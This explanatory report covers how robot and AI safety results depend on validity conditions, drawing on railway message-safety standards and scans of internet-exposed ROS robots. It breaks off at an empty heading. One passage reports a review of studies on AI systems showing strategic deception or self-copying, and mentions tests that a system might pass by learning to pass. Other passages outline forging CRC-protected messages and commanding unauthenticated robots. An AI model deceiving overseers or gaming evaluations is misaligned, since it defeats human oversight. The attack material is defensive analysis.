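# Transferring safety results from closed test settings to open deployment in robotics and AI

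## Safety results and the conditions they depend on

Engineers usually show that a robot or an AI system is safe in a setting they control, such as a laboratory, a simulation or a mathematical model. The result holds in deployment only if the conditions it depends on are also met there. Suppose a company builds a delivery robot for hospital corridors. Its engineers prove that the robot will never drive into anything as long as its position sensor is off by no more than 10 cm, and the sensor stays within that limit in the hospital. The company then sells the same robot to a warehouse full of metal racks, where reflections throw the sensor off by as much as 40 cm. The proof is still correct, but the robot can now hit a shelf because the sensor no longer meets the proof's condition.

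A *safety result* is a proof, measurement or test outcome that someone offers as evidence that a system avoids some harm. A *validity condition*, which many sources call an assumption, is something that must be true for the safety result to hold. The hospital is the *source setting*, where the engineers obtained the result, and the warehouse is the *target setting*, where the buyer wants to rely on it.

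### What a proof covers

The invented robot has a real counterpart. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem-proving program to show that a whole class of robot controllers has a property called passive safety: the robot never collides while it is moving, though a moving obstacle may still run into it once it has stopped. One of their theorems allows for a position sensor whose error never exceeds a bound, written Δp. Under that theorem the controller may pick a new path only if the measured distance to an obstacle is greater than

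v²/2b + V·v/b + Δp + (A/b + 1)(A·ε²/2 + ε(v + V))

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking deceleration, A its maximum acceleration, V the top speed of any obstacle, and ε the longest time between two control decisions. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far an obstacle can travel while the robot brakes. The last term accounts for the distance both can travel before the next decision and the extra braking needed if the robot speeds up in that time.

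With made-up but reasonable values (1 m/s for both speeds, 1 m/s² for both accelerations, a decision every tenth of a second), the terms other than Δp come to 1.91 m. Adding 10 cm for sensor error gives 2.01 m, so a measured distance of 2.02 m passes the check. If the sensor is off by 40 cm, the obstacle may be only 1.62 m away, which is 29 cm less than the robot needs.

The sensor bound is only one of the conditions in that expression. A forklift faster than V or worn brakes would also invalidate the result. Mitsch and colleagues suggest taking such bounds from the manufacturer's specification or from experimental measurements, but any measurement is made in a particular place. They also point out that if a bound holds only with a certain probability, the guarantee becomes a probability of safety.

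Testing a real robot in a real corridor requires no model of the corridor, but it covers only the situations that came up. A proof covers every possible run of the model, but it cannot show whether the model is realistic, as Mitsch and colleagues concede. The textbook chapter *Safety*, written for people who build products around machine learning, adds that accidents can still happen despite a formal proof, because the requirements may be incomplete or the system may behave in ways outside the model.

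### Open systems and shifting data

Some validity conditions concern who can access the system. A *closed system* has known and fixed participants, and outsiders cannot reach it. An *open system* can be joined or reached by unknown, changing or hostile participants. If the hospital robot takes its orders from a single computer over a private cable, its designers can assume that every message is honest. They may never write this condition down, because the cable keeps outsiders from sending messages. If the same robot is then connected to the internet, the condition no longer holds, even though the software has not changed.

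Other conditions concern data. *Distribution shift* is a statistical difference between the data in the source setting and the data in the target setting. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In the first, called covariate shift, the probability p(x) of an input x changes, while p(y|x), the probability of each outcome y given that input, stays the same. In the second, called concept shift, p(y|x) changes and p(x) stays the same.

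*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then receives different inputs when it has to work at night. For robots that learn by trial and error, the paper similarly distinguishes a change in what the sensors pick up from a change in how the world responds, such as a different grip between tyre and floor. An engineer can often catch a change of inputs by comparing new sensor readings with old ones. But if only the grip has changed, the readings look normal until the robot brakes, and the first sign of trouble is a longer stopping distance.

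(Hodge and colleagues also use the phrase "closed-world assumption", which has little to do with closed networks. It means that the data for training, testing and use all come from one distribution. A robot on a sealed network can violate it as soon as someone changes the corridor lights.)

Much of machine learning theory assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, notes that the theory's statistical guarantees apply only to such inputs, and that errors can be arbitrarily large if real use concentrates where the training data were sparse. Some methods require only exchangeability, a weaker condition under which the order of the data carries no information.

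The broader idea is *external validity*, the extent to which a study's conclusion holds outside the study's conditions. Mukundan and colleagues list populations, circumstances, time periods and workflows among the things that can differ. They cite an experiment by Bean and colleagues, with 1,298 participants, that shows how much the workflow matters. Language models did well on ten medical scenarios when the researchers tested them alone. But people who consulted the models identified the relevant medical conditions less accurately than people who used whatever they normally would, partly because those consulting the models left out information the models needed. A score for the model alone depends on complete case descriptions, which patients don't supply. When the differences between two settings are known, a transport formula can sometimes correct for them.

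### From the model to the machine

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the dependence on conditions into a single formula. Their subject is cyber-physical systems, meaning machines in which software controls physical equipment, and the formula reads:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The letters stand for the following.

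| Symbol | Meaning | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| m | the model that engineers use at design time | the equations for motion, braking and sensor error |
| x | material from before deployment, such as datasets and calibration logs | the hospital measurements behind the 10 cm figure |
| w | the real system | the robot in the warehouse |
| e | the conditions it meets in operation | racks, floor, lighting, traffic |
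| u | all four together: (w, e, m, x) | the robot and warehouse, paired with the equations and hospital data |
| Ĝ | the guarantee as a property of the model | no collision while moving, in the equations |
| G | the guarantee as a property of the real system | no collision while moving, on the warehouse floor |
| A | the conditions that link model and reality | the real sensor error stays within 10 cm, and the rest |

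If the model has the property, and the conditions linking the model to the real system are true, then the real system has the property too. A single condition may involve all four ingredients. One example is "no distribution shift", which compares what the real system encounters in its environment with the data the model is based on.

If A is false, the guarantee about the model, Ĝ, still holds, because it was proved from the model's equations. However, nothing follows about whether the real robot is safe or unsafe. It may run for years without touching a shelf, perhaps because the staff keep the aisles clear, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect this. The formula correctly does not imply that the guarantee fails whenever an assumption does, although Li and colleagues' definition of an assumption as a necessary condition for the guarantee could suggest this.

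The formula also holds only if A includes every condition the safety result depends on. Suppose the engineers write down the sensor bound but forget the top speed of obstacles. Every condition on their list can then be true in the warehouse while a fast forklift makes a collision possible, so the implication fails. In one respect, a missing condition is worse than a false one, because checking the list item by item won't reveal it.

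Li and colleagues wrote the formula for theorems and computational analyses, but test results need the same kind of bridge to deployment. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets out three requirements for inferring behaviour in deployment from behaviour in a safety test. The sample must be large enough to separate a real difference from noise. The test inputs must represent the inputs in deployment. Good performance must extend beyond the particular items in the test, so that a pass is evidence of safety rather than of having learned to pass. More testing of the same kind helps only with the first requirement. The other two are validity conditions in the sense used here.

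### A survey of stated conditions

Li and colleagues searched 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 for guarantees and the assumptions behind them. Of these papers, 43 dealt with verification, 36 with control, and 25 with runtime assurance (checking and correcting a system while it operates). The researchers included implicit assumptions, and treated phrases like "provided that", as well as the word "assume", as clues. They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, which they sorted using 14 tags for assumptions and 9 for guarantees. One item could take several tags. For example, a timing limit on a camera system counts under both timing and perception. The percentages below are therefore shares of 637 assumption tags and 496 guarantee tags.

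Of the assumptions, 53.8% were about modelling, meaning how the mathematics represents the system and how faithfully. Another 19.0% concerned external constraints such as the environment, other agents and faults, 18.7% were physical, and 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Safety was the most common guarantee at 27%, followed by feasibility (19%), performance (18%) and reliability (16%).

Sensing's share is small for a literature so concerned with safety, since a robot can only avoid what its sensors detect. Li and colleagues also found that perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than of the support for feasibility or performance. They infer that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so. They cite a controller by Yang and Ozay as an exception, because its safety guarantee explicitly assumes that no more than k of any m consecutive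 measurements are lost. An engineer could check whether that limit holds at a new site.

The inference is plausible, but the 8.5% is weak evidence for it, partly because nobody knows what the right share would be. Li and colleagues admit that their broad "abstraction" tag may have included assumptions that belonged under sensing, and that authors short of pages may have left out conditions they had checked. The coding was manual and needed judgement, with a second coding of 10–20% of the material as a check. The comparison between kinds of guarantee is probably more reliable, because a bias in the tagging should affect safety and feasibility similarly, but some of the counts behind it are small.

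Li and colleagues left out research on security and human-machine interaction for practical reasons, which limits the survey's relevance to open systems. Security guarantees make up 1% of their tags, but this figure is almost no evidence of how security researchers write. The survey also cannot show how often robotics papers assume without saying so that no attacker can reach the robot.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of whether AI systems show properties such as strategic deception or the ability to copy themselves. Three members of the team independently rated each study against a fixed list of questions about its validity, and none of the 19 reached high external validity. Most of the studies report signs of danger, and these findings may not carry over from artificial settings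 to real use, just as reassuring ones may not. Uuk and colleagues suspect that this weakness in the evidence leads people to underestimate the risk. Their ratings involve judgement and cover systems available up to mid-2025. They add that a realistic enough test of the most dangerous abilities might be one that no responsible researcher could run.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the same problem an "evaluation gap" between pre-release tests and real-world performance. It mentions error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, which implies that some harms came to light only in deployment.

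### Four points at which a condition can be lost

The people who obtain a safety result must tell those who rely on it the conditions under which it is valid, and those conditions must continue to hold. This can fail at four points. The classification is original to this report, and a single case can involve failures at more than one point.

1. **It was never stated.** The hospital engineers have only ever worked with a good sensor, and their proof treats the measured position as the true one. The warehouse has no figure to check. Someone has to reconstruct the condition from the proof or the test set-up, often after something has gone wrong.

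2. **It was stated but not passed on.** The 10 cm limit stands in the theorem, and the sales brochure has "mathematically proven collision-free". Here the knowledge exists and a buyer who asked for the original document would find it. The buyer has little reason to ask.

3. **It was passed on but not checked in the target setting.** The limit is in the installation manual, and the installer never measures the sensor among the metal racks. Carelessness is one explanation, but cost is another: to find out how far off a position sensor is, the installer needs some more accurate way of finding the robot's position.

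4. **It was true at first and later ceased to be.** The installer measures an error of 6 cm and signs the form. Then the sensor's mounting works loose, or the warehouse puts up new racks. Hodge and colleagues list degrading sensor mountings among the causes of distribution shift, along with weather beyond what the designers expected and the use of a machine outside the domain its makers had in mind.

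A check at installation can deal with the third problem but not the fourth, which requires monitoring during use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes that, for each monitored condition, operators specify the signal and how often to read it, the threshold at which the condition no longer counts as true, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. The deadline is easy to overlook. With the earlier numbers, the robot needs 1.91 m of actual distance to stop safely, so a sensor alarm that sounds when a forklift is 1.5 m away comes too late.

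## Railway and factory safety messages on closed networks

In railway signalling, the standard includes the conditions under which a safety result is valid. Signalling computers send each other messages such as "maximum speed 30 km/h", and a wrong or missing message can cause a collision. These messages traditionally travelled over closed systems of proprietary equipment, so designers had little reason to consider outsiders. The European standard EN 50159 still requires anyone who relies on a network being closed to show that it is closed.

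The standard began as two documents. *EN 50159-1* (2001), from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, dealt with closed systems. CENELEC had extended the document's scope from the data cable inside a vehicle to every closed system with a known layout and a known maximum number of participants. The second part, which SIST (2002), the Slovenian standards institute, reissued, dealt with open systems. It assumed that an open network might have any property, so a designer could use the network's known behaviour to predict performance but not to argue for safety.

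CENELEC merged the two parts into *EN 50159:2010* (2010), and IEC (2014), the international standards body for electrical technology, based its own railway standard on that edition. The current edition is *EN 50159:2026* (2026). According to EVS (2026), Estonia's national standards body, the Estonian version has been valid since 1 September 2026.

### What makes a network closed

The standard applies to "transmission systems", meaning everything that carries messages between two pieces of safety equipment, such as cables, switches and radio links. The 2010 rules, which NEN (2010) published in the Netherlands, set three preconditions for category 1, the closed kind:

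1. The number of devices that can be connected is known and fixed, whether or not they have a safety role.
2. The characteristics of the network, such as its cables and its worst-case environment, are known and stay the same for its whole life.
3. The risk of unauthorised access is negligible.

The designer must describe the configuration in the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

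A network that meets the third precondition but fails at least one of the others is in category 2. It counts as open, but its designer may still assume that nobody is attacking it. A network that fails the third precondition is in category 3. NEN's example of category 1 is the short air gap between a beacon on the track and an antenna on the train. Its example of category 2 is a railway's own wide-area network linking several sites, and its examples of category 3 are the internet and Wi-Fi. GSM-R, the mobile radio system made for railways, is also category 3, because outsiders can reach a radio signal even if the railway owns the transmitters.

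An engineer can check the first two preconditions against an inventory. The third requires judgement, because the January 2025 draft of *EN 50159:2026* defines a negligible risk as one so low that further measures would be unreasonable, without giving a numerical threshold.

### Seven errors and their defences

The standard reduces everything that can go wrong with a message, whatever the cause, from lightning to sabotage, to seven basic errors. The table shows which defences can help against each error and how strong they need to be in each category, according to a rough guide in NEN. The guide doesn't replace an analysis of the particular railway.

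| Error | Example | Possible defences | Cat. 1 | Cat. 2 | Cat. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | An old "250 km/h" message arrives again on a slow section | sequence number, time stamp | weak | strong | strong |
| Deletion | An emergency stop message disappears | sequence number | weak | strong | strong |
| Insertion | A third device's message lands in the stream | sequence number, source identifier, feedback message, identification procedure | weak | strong | strong |
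| Resequencing | Messages arrive in the wrong order | sequence number, time stamp | weak | weak | strong |
| Corruption | "30 km/h" becomes "250 km/h" | safety code, cryptography | strong | strong | strong |
| Delay | Heavy traffic holds a message up | time stamp, time-out | weak | strong | strong |
| Masquerade | An outsider poses as a legitimate sender | feedback message, identification procedure, cryptography | none | none | strong |

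A sequence number is a running count that the sender adds to each message. The receiver detects a deleted message by a gap in the count and a repeated message by a number it has already received. A time-out is a limit on how long the receiver waits for a message before treating the silence as an error. In an identification procedure, two devices exchange information, and may transform it, so that each can check that the other behaves as the right device would. A safety code is extra data calculated from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ.

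Most networks already add their own check code, but the standard does not allow the safety equipment to rely on it. The safety code must also differ from the network's code, because an identical calculation may miss the same corruption.

On a category 1 network, designers need only a safety code, sequence numbers or time stamps where necessary, and identifiers where there are several senders or receivers. They can leave out cryptography, so they do not have to produce, distribute and replace secret keys. This depends on the third precondition, because if outsiders can reach the network, masquerade needs a strong defence instead of none.

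### Safety messages in factories

In factories too, an emergency-stop button and the robot it stops may share a network with ordinary production data. IEC 61784-3, the international standard for safety communication on industrial networks, puts the safety functions in the devices at each end and treats the network between them as untrusted. Engineers call such a network a "black channel". PROFIsafe, one of the protocols the standard covers, protects each safety message with a counter, a time limit, an address check and a check code. CENELEC had already taken this approach for closed railway networks in 2001, placing the safety procedures in the end equipment so that the network did not have to be trusted.

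The two industries also share much of their list of errors. In *Safety of Digital Communications in Machines*, Alanen, Hietikko and Malm (2004) applied the railway list to machinery and added inconsistency, in which two receivers have different versions of the same data. They concluded that wireless links change how likely each type of error is but add no new types, so the same defences still work.

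This is true of the list, which already includes masquerade. But switching from cable to radio can move a network from category 1 to category 3, where the reduced set of defences that was enough on the cable is no longer enough. An engineer who remembers only that "the same defences work" could carry over to radio a design that has no cryptography.

"Masquerade" can mean different things in factory and railway documents. The table in OPC Foundation's *5.3 Safety measures*, part of a specification for exchanging factory data, matches safety measures to the errors in IEC 61784-3. Its measures against masquerade are a message counter, a set of identifiers and a data check, none of which needs a secret key. That makes sense if the error is accidental, and Alanen and colleagues describe masquerade as a mix-up between safety messages and other messages. In the draft of *EN 50159:2026*, however,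 a masqueraded message is one intentionally designed to look authentic. A factory device can therefore pass its own industry's check for masquerade without any protection against deliberately forged messages.

### Random faults and deliberate attack

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose an emergency-stop function may fail dangerously at most 10⁻⁷ times an hour, and its designers allot 1% of this allowance to communication, a common rule in factory automation. Communication may then cause at most 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour. Each message carries a 32-bit check code, and one message an hour reaches the receiver corrupted at random. A random 32-bit value matches the correct code with a probability of 1 in 2³², so the expected rate of undetected errors is

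1 per hour × 2⁻³² ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about one undetected error in 490,000 years, and it is within the limit. Five corrupted messages an hour would exceed it.

The result depends on the corruption being random. NEN warns that the errors a safety code has to catch are often not random, because the network's own code has already removed the simple ones. The standard therefore recommends using no figure lower than the worst case of the random-error model. It also requires designers to analyse faults with a pattern, such as a line stuck at zero or a message with every bit inverted. With a simple check code, an all-zero message has an all-zero code, so a line stuck at zero could pass the check.

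The calculated probability of detecting a corrupted message doesn't apply to deliberate forgeries, because the usual check code, a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), uses a published calculation and no secret. Anyone who can send messages on the network can write "maximum speed 250 km/h", calculate the matching code and attach it. The receiver will find no mismatch, so the check code has zero probability of detecting the forgery. The other defences don't help much if the attacker can observe the traffic and read the sender's identifier and the next sequence number.

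Åkerberg and Björkman reported this weakness in PROFIsafe in *Exploring Network Security in PROFIsafe* (2009). They found that an attacker with access to the network could change safety data without the protocol's own measures detecting it. This doesn't contradict the protocol's safety calculations, which concern accidental faults. It means that a certificate based on those calculations is evidence of safety only where something else keeps attackers out. (The software connecting the parts of many research robots had no authentication either.)

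The sender calculates a message authentication code from the message and a secret key, so an attacker who doesn't know the key has to guess the code. Each guess at a 32-bit code again has a 1 in 2³² chance of being right, but the attacker chooses how often to try. At a thousand guesses a second, a correct one would take about 50 days on average if the receiver allowed the attempts to continue. Thirty-two bits may therefore be too few against an attacker, even though the same number protects against noise for hundreds of thousands of years.

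Encrypting messages does not always prevent an attacker from altering them undetected. NEN rates a CRC as unsuitable under stream ciphers, which encrypt a message by combining it bit by bit with a secret sequence. Without knowing the key, an attacker can combine the encrypted message in the same way with another message that has a valid CRC. This also combines the two CRCs, so the altered message still passes the check after decryption.

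### Adding a remote-maintenance link

Suppose a signalling network has been in category 1 for years, and a contractor connects a router so that technicians can read fault logs from their office. If outsiders can reach the signalling network from the internet through this router, the third precondition no longer holds. Genuine messages still arrive in order with correct check codes, so the safety equipment detects no errors. To find the problem, somebody would have to compare the actual connections with the configuration in the safety case.

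The type of link also matters. NEN lists a dial-up telephone connection for diagnosing an interlocking (the equipment that prevents conflicting train routes) as an example of category 2, provided that staff use it only occasionally and at unpredictable times. According to the same document, designers usually can't rule out attacks on a network connected to public networks. The two passages are compatible only if the rarity of the calls keeps the risk of unauthorised access negligible. That argument wouldn't apply to a permanent internet connection, even if technicians used it for the same work.

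The 2010 edition does require a review in many such cases. Its first precondition requires a review of the effects on the safety case before any configuration change, and a new router is plainly a change. But suppose the contractor instead plugs a mobile modem into a diagnostic computer already on the network. The signalling cable hasn't changed, and a contractor who counts only the devices on it will find the same number as before. The third precondition has failed, and it is the only one in the 2010 text that doesn't require any later review.

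The January 2025 draft of *EN 50159:2026* fills this gap. It requires a review of the access risk when major parameters change, and a new check of all three preconditions if a closed network is connected to any other network, even another closed one. The second requirement would cover the modem because it depends on the connection, not the number of devices.

A second gap concerns older railways. In 2001, CENELEC exempted systems that had already been accepted from its rules for closed networks, but applied the rules to later modifications as far as reasonably practicable. The scope of *EN 50159:2010* kept the exemption but dropped the sentence about modifications, so an operator adding a link to an old line could argue that the 2010 edition didn't apply. *EN 50159:2026* restored the sentence, although "reasonably practicable" still leaves room for dispute.

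The rules on review specify what must happen but not who must do it. The contractor who installs the link, the telecoms company that carries it and the engineers who maintain the safety case may belong to different organisations. NEN notes that a telecoms contract may limit the provider's responsibility for the network's performance. The safety engineers may not know there is anything to review unless the railway's own procedures require the installer to tell them.

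Even a proper review under the 2010 edition would have covered only part of the danger, because that edition considers attacks made through messages to safety applications but not general IT security. EVS (2020) still lists this exclusion after the 2020 amendment. An intruder might also use a maintenance link to alter the software in the signalling equipment. The altered equipment could then send false messages with the correct secret key, and cryptography would not expose them. Both the 2010 edition and the 2025 draft state that meeting their requirements does not protect against misuse by authorised sources, which the safety case has to address separately.

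For category 3 networks, the new edition refers these questions to cybersecurity standards. The draft cites CLC/TS 50701, a European specification for railways, and IEC 63452, an international standard that was still in preparation when the draft circulated. Security specialists are better placed to keep such rules up to date than a committee on message errors. But the referral applies only if somebody first decides that the risk of unauthorised access is not negligible, and that person may be a safety engineer with little experience of attacks. In Britain, a code of practice from NPSA, the government's protective security authority, gives railway safety engineers and managers guidance on security threats that could affect safety.

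## Research robots that trusted their network

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is free software for connecting the parts of a robot, and robotics researchers use it more than any other platform. Despite its name, it runs on top of an operating system, usually Linux. Its designers left out cryptography. A railway engineer who wants to do the same must first show that the network is closed, but nobody who installs ROS has to show this.

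### How ROS programs exchange messages

A robot that uses ROS runs many small programs called nodes. One node might read the camera, another plan a path and a third drive the wheels. They exchange data through named channels called topics. The camera node publishes its images on a topic, and any node that uses them subscribes to it. In ROS 1, the first version, a central program called the master records which nodes publish on each topic. A new subscriber gets the publishers' addresses from the master and then connects to them directly. The nodes can run on different computers, so a researcher can leave motor control on the robot and move heavy image processing to a desktop.

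The ROS 1 master answers any computer that can reach it, without requiring a password or other proof of identity. A stranger who can reach it may therefore be able to read the robot's sensors or send it commands, and the node that drives the wheels cannot distinguish those commands from the path planner's. If a laboratory tests whether such a robot stops for people, the validity of the result also depends on everyone who can reach the master being trustworthy.

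The condition made sense where ROS began. Gerkey (2014) explains in *Why ROS 2?* that ROS started in 2007 as the development environment for the PR2, a research robot from Willow Garage. The developers of ROS had in mind a single robot with powerful onboard computers, an excellent network and mostly academic users. They also wanted as much flexibility as possible, and Fazzari (2019) writes in *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* that ROS 1 prioritized flexibility over security.

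In *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018) write that the designers deliberately left security out of ROS because they had no clear model of the threats and were not security experts. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) gives another reason, that flawed security is worse than none. This argument is reasonable, since people may rely on flawed security, but it holds only if they know that ROS has none.

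The first ROS robots, the PR2s, each shipped with a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that only authorised computers can join. People who later put ROS on other robots got the software without the VPN and had to restrict access themselves. Tellex told Brown University that the designers of ROS "explicitly left security to the end users".

### Exposed robots in university laboratories

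DeMarinis and colleagues at Brown measured how often users had left ROS exposed to the internet. In three scans between December 2017 and January 2018, they probed every public address in IPv4, the older internet address system, for a ROS master. When one answered, they requested little more than the names of its topics and settings. They found 144, 122 and 102 exposed hosts (computers reachable over the internet) across 28 countries. More than 70% were on the networks of universities or research institutions.

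Two of the exposed robots, a drone and a two-armed Baxter, belonged to the research team. The laboratory had opened a path through its router so that researchers could operate the Baxter remotely. Nobody closed it when the project ended, and the robot stayed exposed for several months. The team tested what an outsider could do and was able to send it arm positions and change the settings of its arm controller, which could have made the arm swing unexpectedly. They thought an outsider might also be able to disable its safe mode.

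Another robot, at the University of Washington, was online because of an important demonstration. With its owners' permission, the Brown team viewed its camera images, made it speak and moved its neck. They needed a file from the owners to move the neck, because the laboratory had never published that command's format. This obstacle was accidental and didn't protect the camera or the speech function.

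In both laboratories the condition had failed because someone needed remote access for a while. A railway would have had to review its safety case before making such a connection. Brown University's *ROS Internet Mapping Project* says that ROS is not broken, because users have to keep unauthorised people away from a ROS host. That is fair to the software, which did what its designers intended. But relying on every user to remember this is a poor safeguard, since even the people who found the problem had forgotten about their own robot.

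### Cleaning robots on the public internet

In *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*, Chen, Der and colleagues repeated the measurement at the University of California, Irvine, scanning three times between September and November 2023.

| | DeMarinis and colleagues, 2017–18 | Chen and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed hosts in each scan | 144, 122, 102 | 202, 196, 185 |
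| Average | 123 | 194 |
| Share on research networks | over 70% | about 35% |
| Cleaning robots | none reported | 56, 65, 50 |
| Hosts without cleaning robots | 144, 122, 102 | 146, 131, 135 |

The average rose by nearly 60%. Cleaning robots, which averaged 57 per scan, account for about four-fifths of the increase. Without them, the 2023 average would be 137, only 12% above the earlier average.

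Despite the similar totals, a smaller share of hosts was on research networks in 2023. The average Brown scan found 123 hosts, with at least 86 on research networks and at most 37 elsewhere. In 2023, about 68 were on research networks and 126 elsewhere. Even if all 57 cleaning robots were among those 126, about 69 other hosts were outside research networks, nearly twice the earlier number. These figures are rough, and a network's owner is an imperfect clue to who is using it. DeMarinis and colleagues saw what was apparently one machine first at a university and then on a consumer internet connection nearby.

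A researcher who installs ROS can read the warning to keep it behind a firewall, but the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner may never have heard of ROS and has no reason to look for the warning. If the manufacturer ships the software without restricting access, the validity condition no longer holds in the home, and the owner, who is the only person who could still restore it, doesn't know it exists.

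### Limits of the scans

Neither team confirmed that real hardware was attached to the hosts, because reading sensor data or moving a stranger's robot would have been intrusive and possibly dangerous. DeMarinis and colleagues counted a host as a robot if its topic names suggested both a sensor and an actuator (a device, such as a motor, that acts on the world) and there was no sign of a simulator. Only 19, 13 and 12 hosts qualified. Many of the rest were simulations or masters with no robot programs running.

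Chen and colleagues used a looser test, counting a host as "likely physical" if they found no sign of simulation, and got an average of 164 per scan. That average includes about seven hosts running the beginners' tutorial, so it is not comparable with Brown's 19. The evidence for the cleaning robots is stronger, because their host names and topics matched recognisable products.

The scans also missed robots that were offline at the time. Of the 381 hosts that Chen and colleagues found, only 61 appeared in all three scans. Nobody knows how many ROS robots there are, so the counts can't be converted into a failure rate. Fifty-seven exposed cleaning robots could be a tiny fraction of those in use, because most home routers block incoming connections by default.

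Evidence of attackers is even scarcer. Chen and colleagues set up 38 decoy ROS hosts around the world in November and December 2023. The decoys received more than 4,000 packets from over 220 addresses, but the team saw no malicious scan aimed at ROS. The probes targeting ROS 2, the second version, came from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and from a Danish university. Some other traffic looked malicious but targeted different software.

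This is mildly reassuring about 2023. It doesn't restore the validity condition, which concerns who can reach the robot, and a few weeks of decoy traffic are weak evidence about later years. An attacker who picked targets from a search engine's results might never have connected to the decoys.

The problem also extended beyond ROS. DeMarinis and colleagues cite a survey of industrial-robot experts in which 30% had robots accessible from the internet and 76% had never had a professional cybersecurity assessment.

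### Optional security in ROS 2

Developers first tried to secure ROS 1 by extending it. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) calls that extension successful but hard to maintain. *Securing Swarms* (2025) judges such additions too poorly developed and maintained to protect ROS 1 adequately.

ROS 2 was a larger redesign, and security was not an obvious part of the original case for it. Gerkey's 2014 list of new uses includes teams of robots, commercial products and "non-ideal networks", by which he meant networks that lose or delay messages. In 2022, however, Macenski and colleagues listed protection against accidental and malicious misuse among the design requirements. ROS 2 now also has a written threat model that separates trusted components from untrusted ones and considers the possibility that third-party software may be malicious.

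ROS 2 has no central master. Its nodes find each other through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an existing communication standard that comes with a security specification. ROS 2 uses three parts of it:

- **Authentication:** each participant proves its identity with a certificate, a digital document signed by an authority that the others trust.
- **Access control:** a signed file states which topics a participant may read or publish on. A camera node, for instance, can be barred from sending wheel commands.
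- **Cryptography:** participants can encrypt messages and detect changes to them.

According to the official ROS 2 documentation, security features are off by default. They stay off even when the right certificates and permission files are in place, until someone turns on a master switch.

A second setting controls what happens when a participant's files are missing or wrong. By default, the participant starts without security. Fazzari notes that protected and unprotected participants won't communicate, so an engineer would probably notice if one node out of twenty had lost its files. But if all twenty look for their files in the wrong folder, they will all start unprotected and exchange messages normally, and the robot will pass its functional tests. Only the strict setting, which stops a badly configured participant from starting, would expose the mistake.

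Security is off by default partly because it takes work to maintain. Every protected unit needs six files, and a researcher who swaps components several times a day would have to keep updating the permissions. *SROS2* (2022), which presents tools for generating and managing the files, argues that robot security will suffer badly unless it is usable. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that keeping track of the new parts of ROS takes continuous attention and repeated security analysis. Still, as in ROS 1, the burden of securing the robot falls on the company that turns a prototype into a product. The company has to remember to switch security on, and the robot's ordinary behaviour won't show that it is off.

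Robots can still receive false data with every protection switched on. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that the protections apply to messages once they enter the communication system, and don't establish whether the data match the robot's physical state. If someone tampers with a position reading before the node publishes it, the other nodes receive a false position that is correctly signed and encrypted. Robots controlled by language models have a related weakness, since an authorised user can ask for something harmful.

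### Connections made by the manufacturer

Even if an owner keeps strangers off the network, the robot may contact the outside world by itself. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took apart a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid that uses ROS 2 and DDS, and monitored its traffic. The robot stayed connected to external servers and sent them audio, images, and data about its surroundings and motors, without notifying the user or asking for consent. Its configuration files were encrypted, but with fixed keys that let him remove part of the encryption offline.

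A firewall that only blocks incoming connections doesn't stop a robot from opening outgoing ones. DeMarinis and colleagues gave a similar warning about home routers in 2018. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a robot security company. He examined only one model, so his findings don't show how common the practice is. He also quotes a review's statement that no major public cyberattack had yet targeted humanoids.

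*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) surveys four-legged robots and finds that their security differs by manufacturer. Boston Dynamics gives each Spot robot its own cryptographic keys, while Unitree robots have had credential weaknesses that affected whole fleets. The survey also describes a Unitree remote-access service that kept robots connected to the manufacturer's servers, potentially without the operator's knowledge, and an attack that could spread from robot to robot over Bluetooth. Sabouri relied on public documents and disclosed flaws, and only 15 of the survey's sources had tested anything on a four-legged robot.

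Sabouri rates protections for communication links as mature enough for field use, while most defences against manipulated sensors are still experimental. A 50 kg robot moving at 3 m/s can also do more physical harm than a vacuum cleaner. Its 225 joules of kinetic energy are enough to injure someone severely, and a delay of 50 milliseconds can make it miss a step on the stairs. An attacker might therefore make it fall by delaying messages, without forging any.

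### Safety rules that cover network access

Safety law and standards have begun to treat an outsider on the network as a possible cause of injury. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires manufacturers to design machines so that connecting another device, directly or remotely, does not create a hazard. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard.

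This moves responsibility from the user, where ROS left it, to the manufacturer. However, neither set of rules covers all the robots in the two scans. ISO 10218 covers only industrial robots. The Machinery Regulation leaves most household appliances, which would include a typical home cleaning robot, to other EU legislation. It also exempts machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories, so a laboratory that builds such a machine and connects it to the internet still has to protect it itself.

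## Robot teams whose membership was fixed

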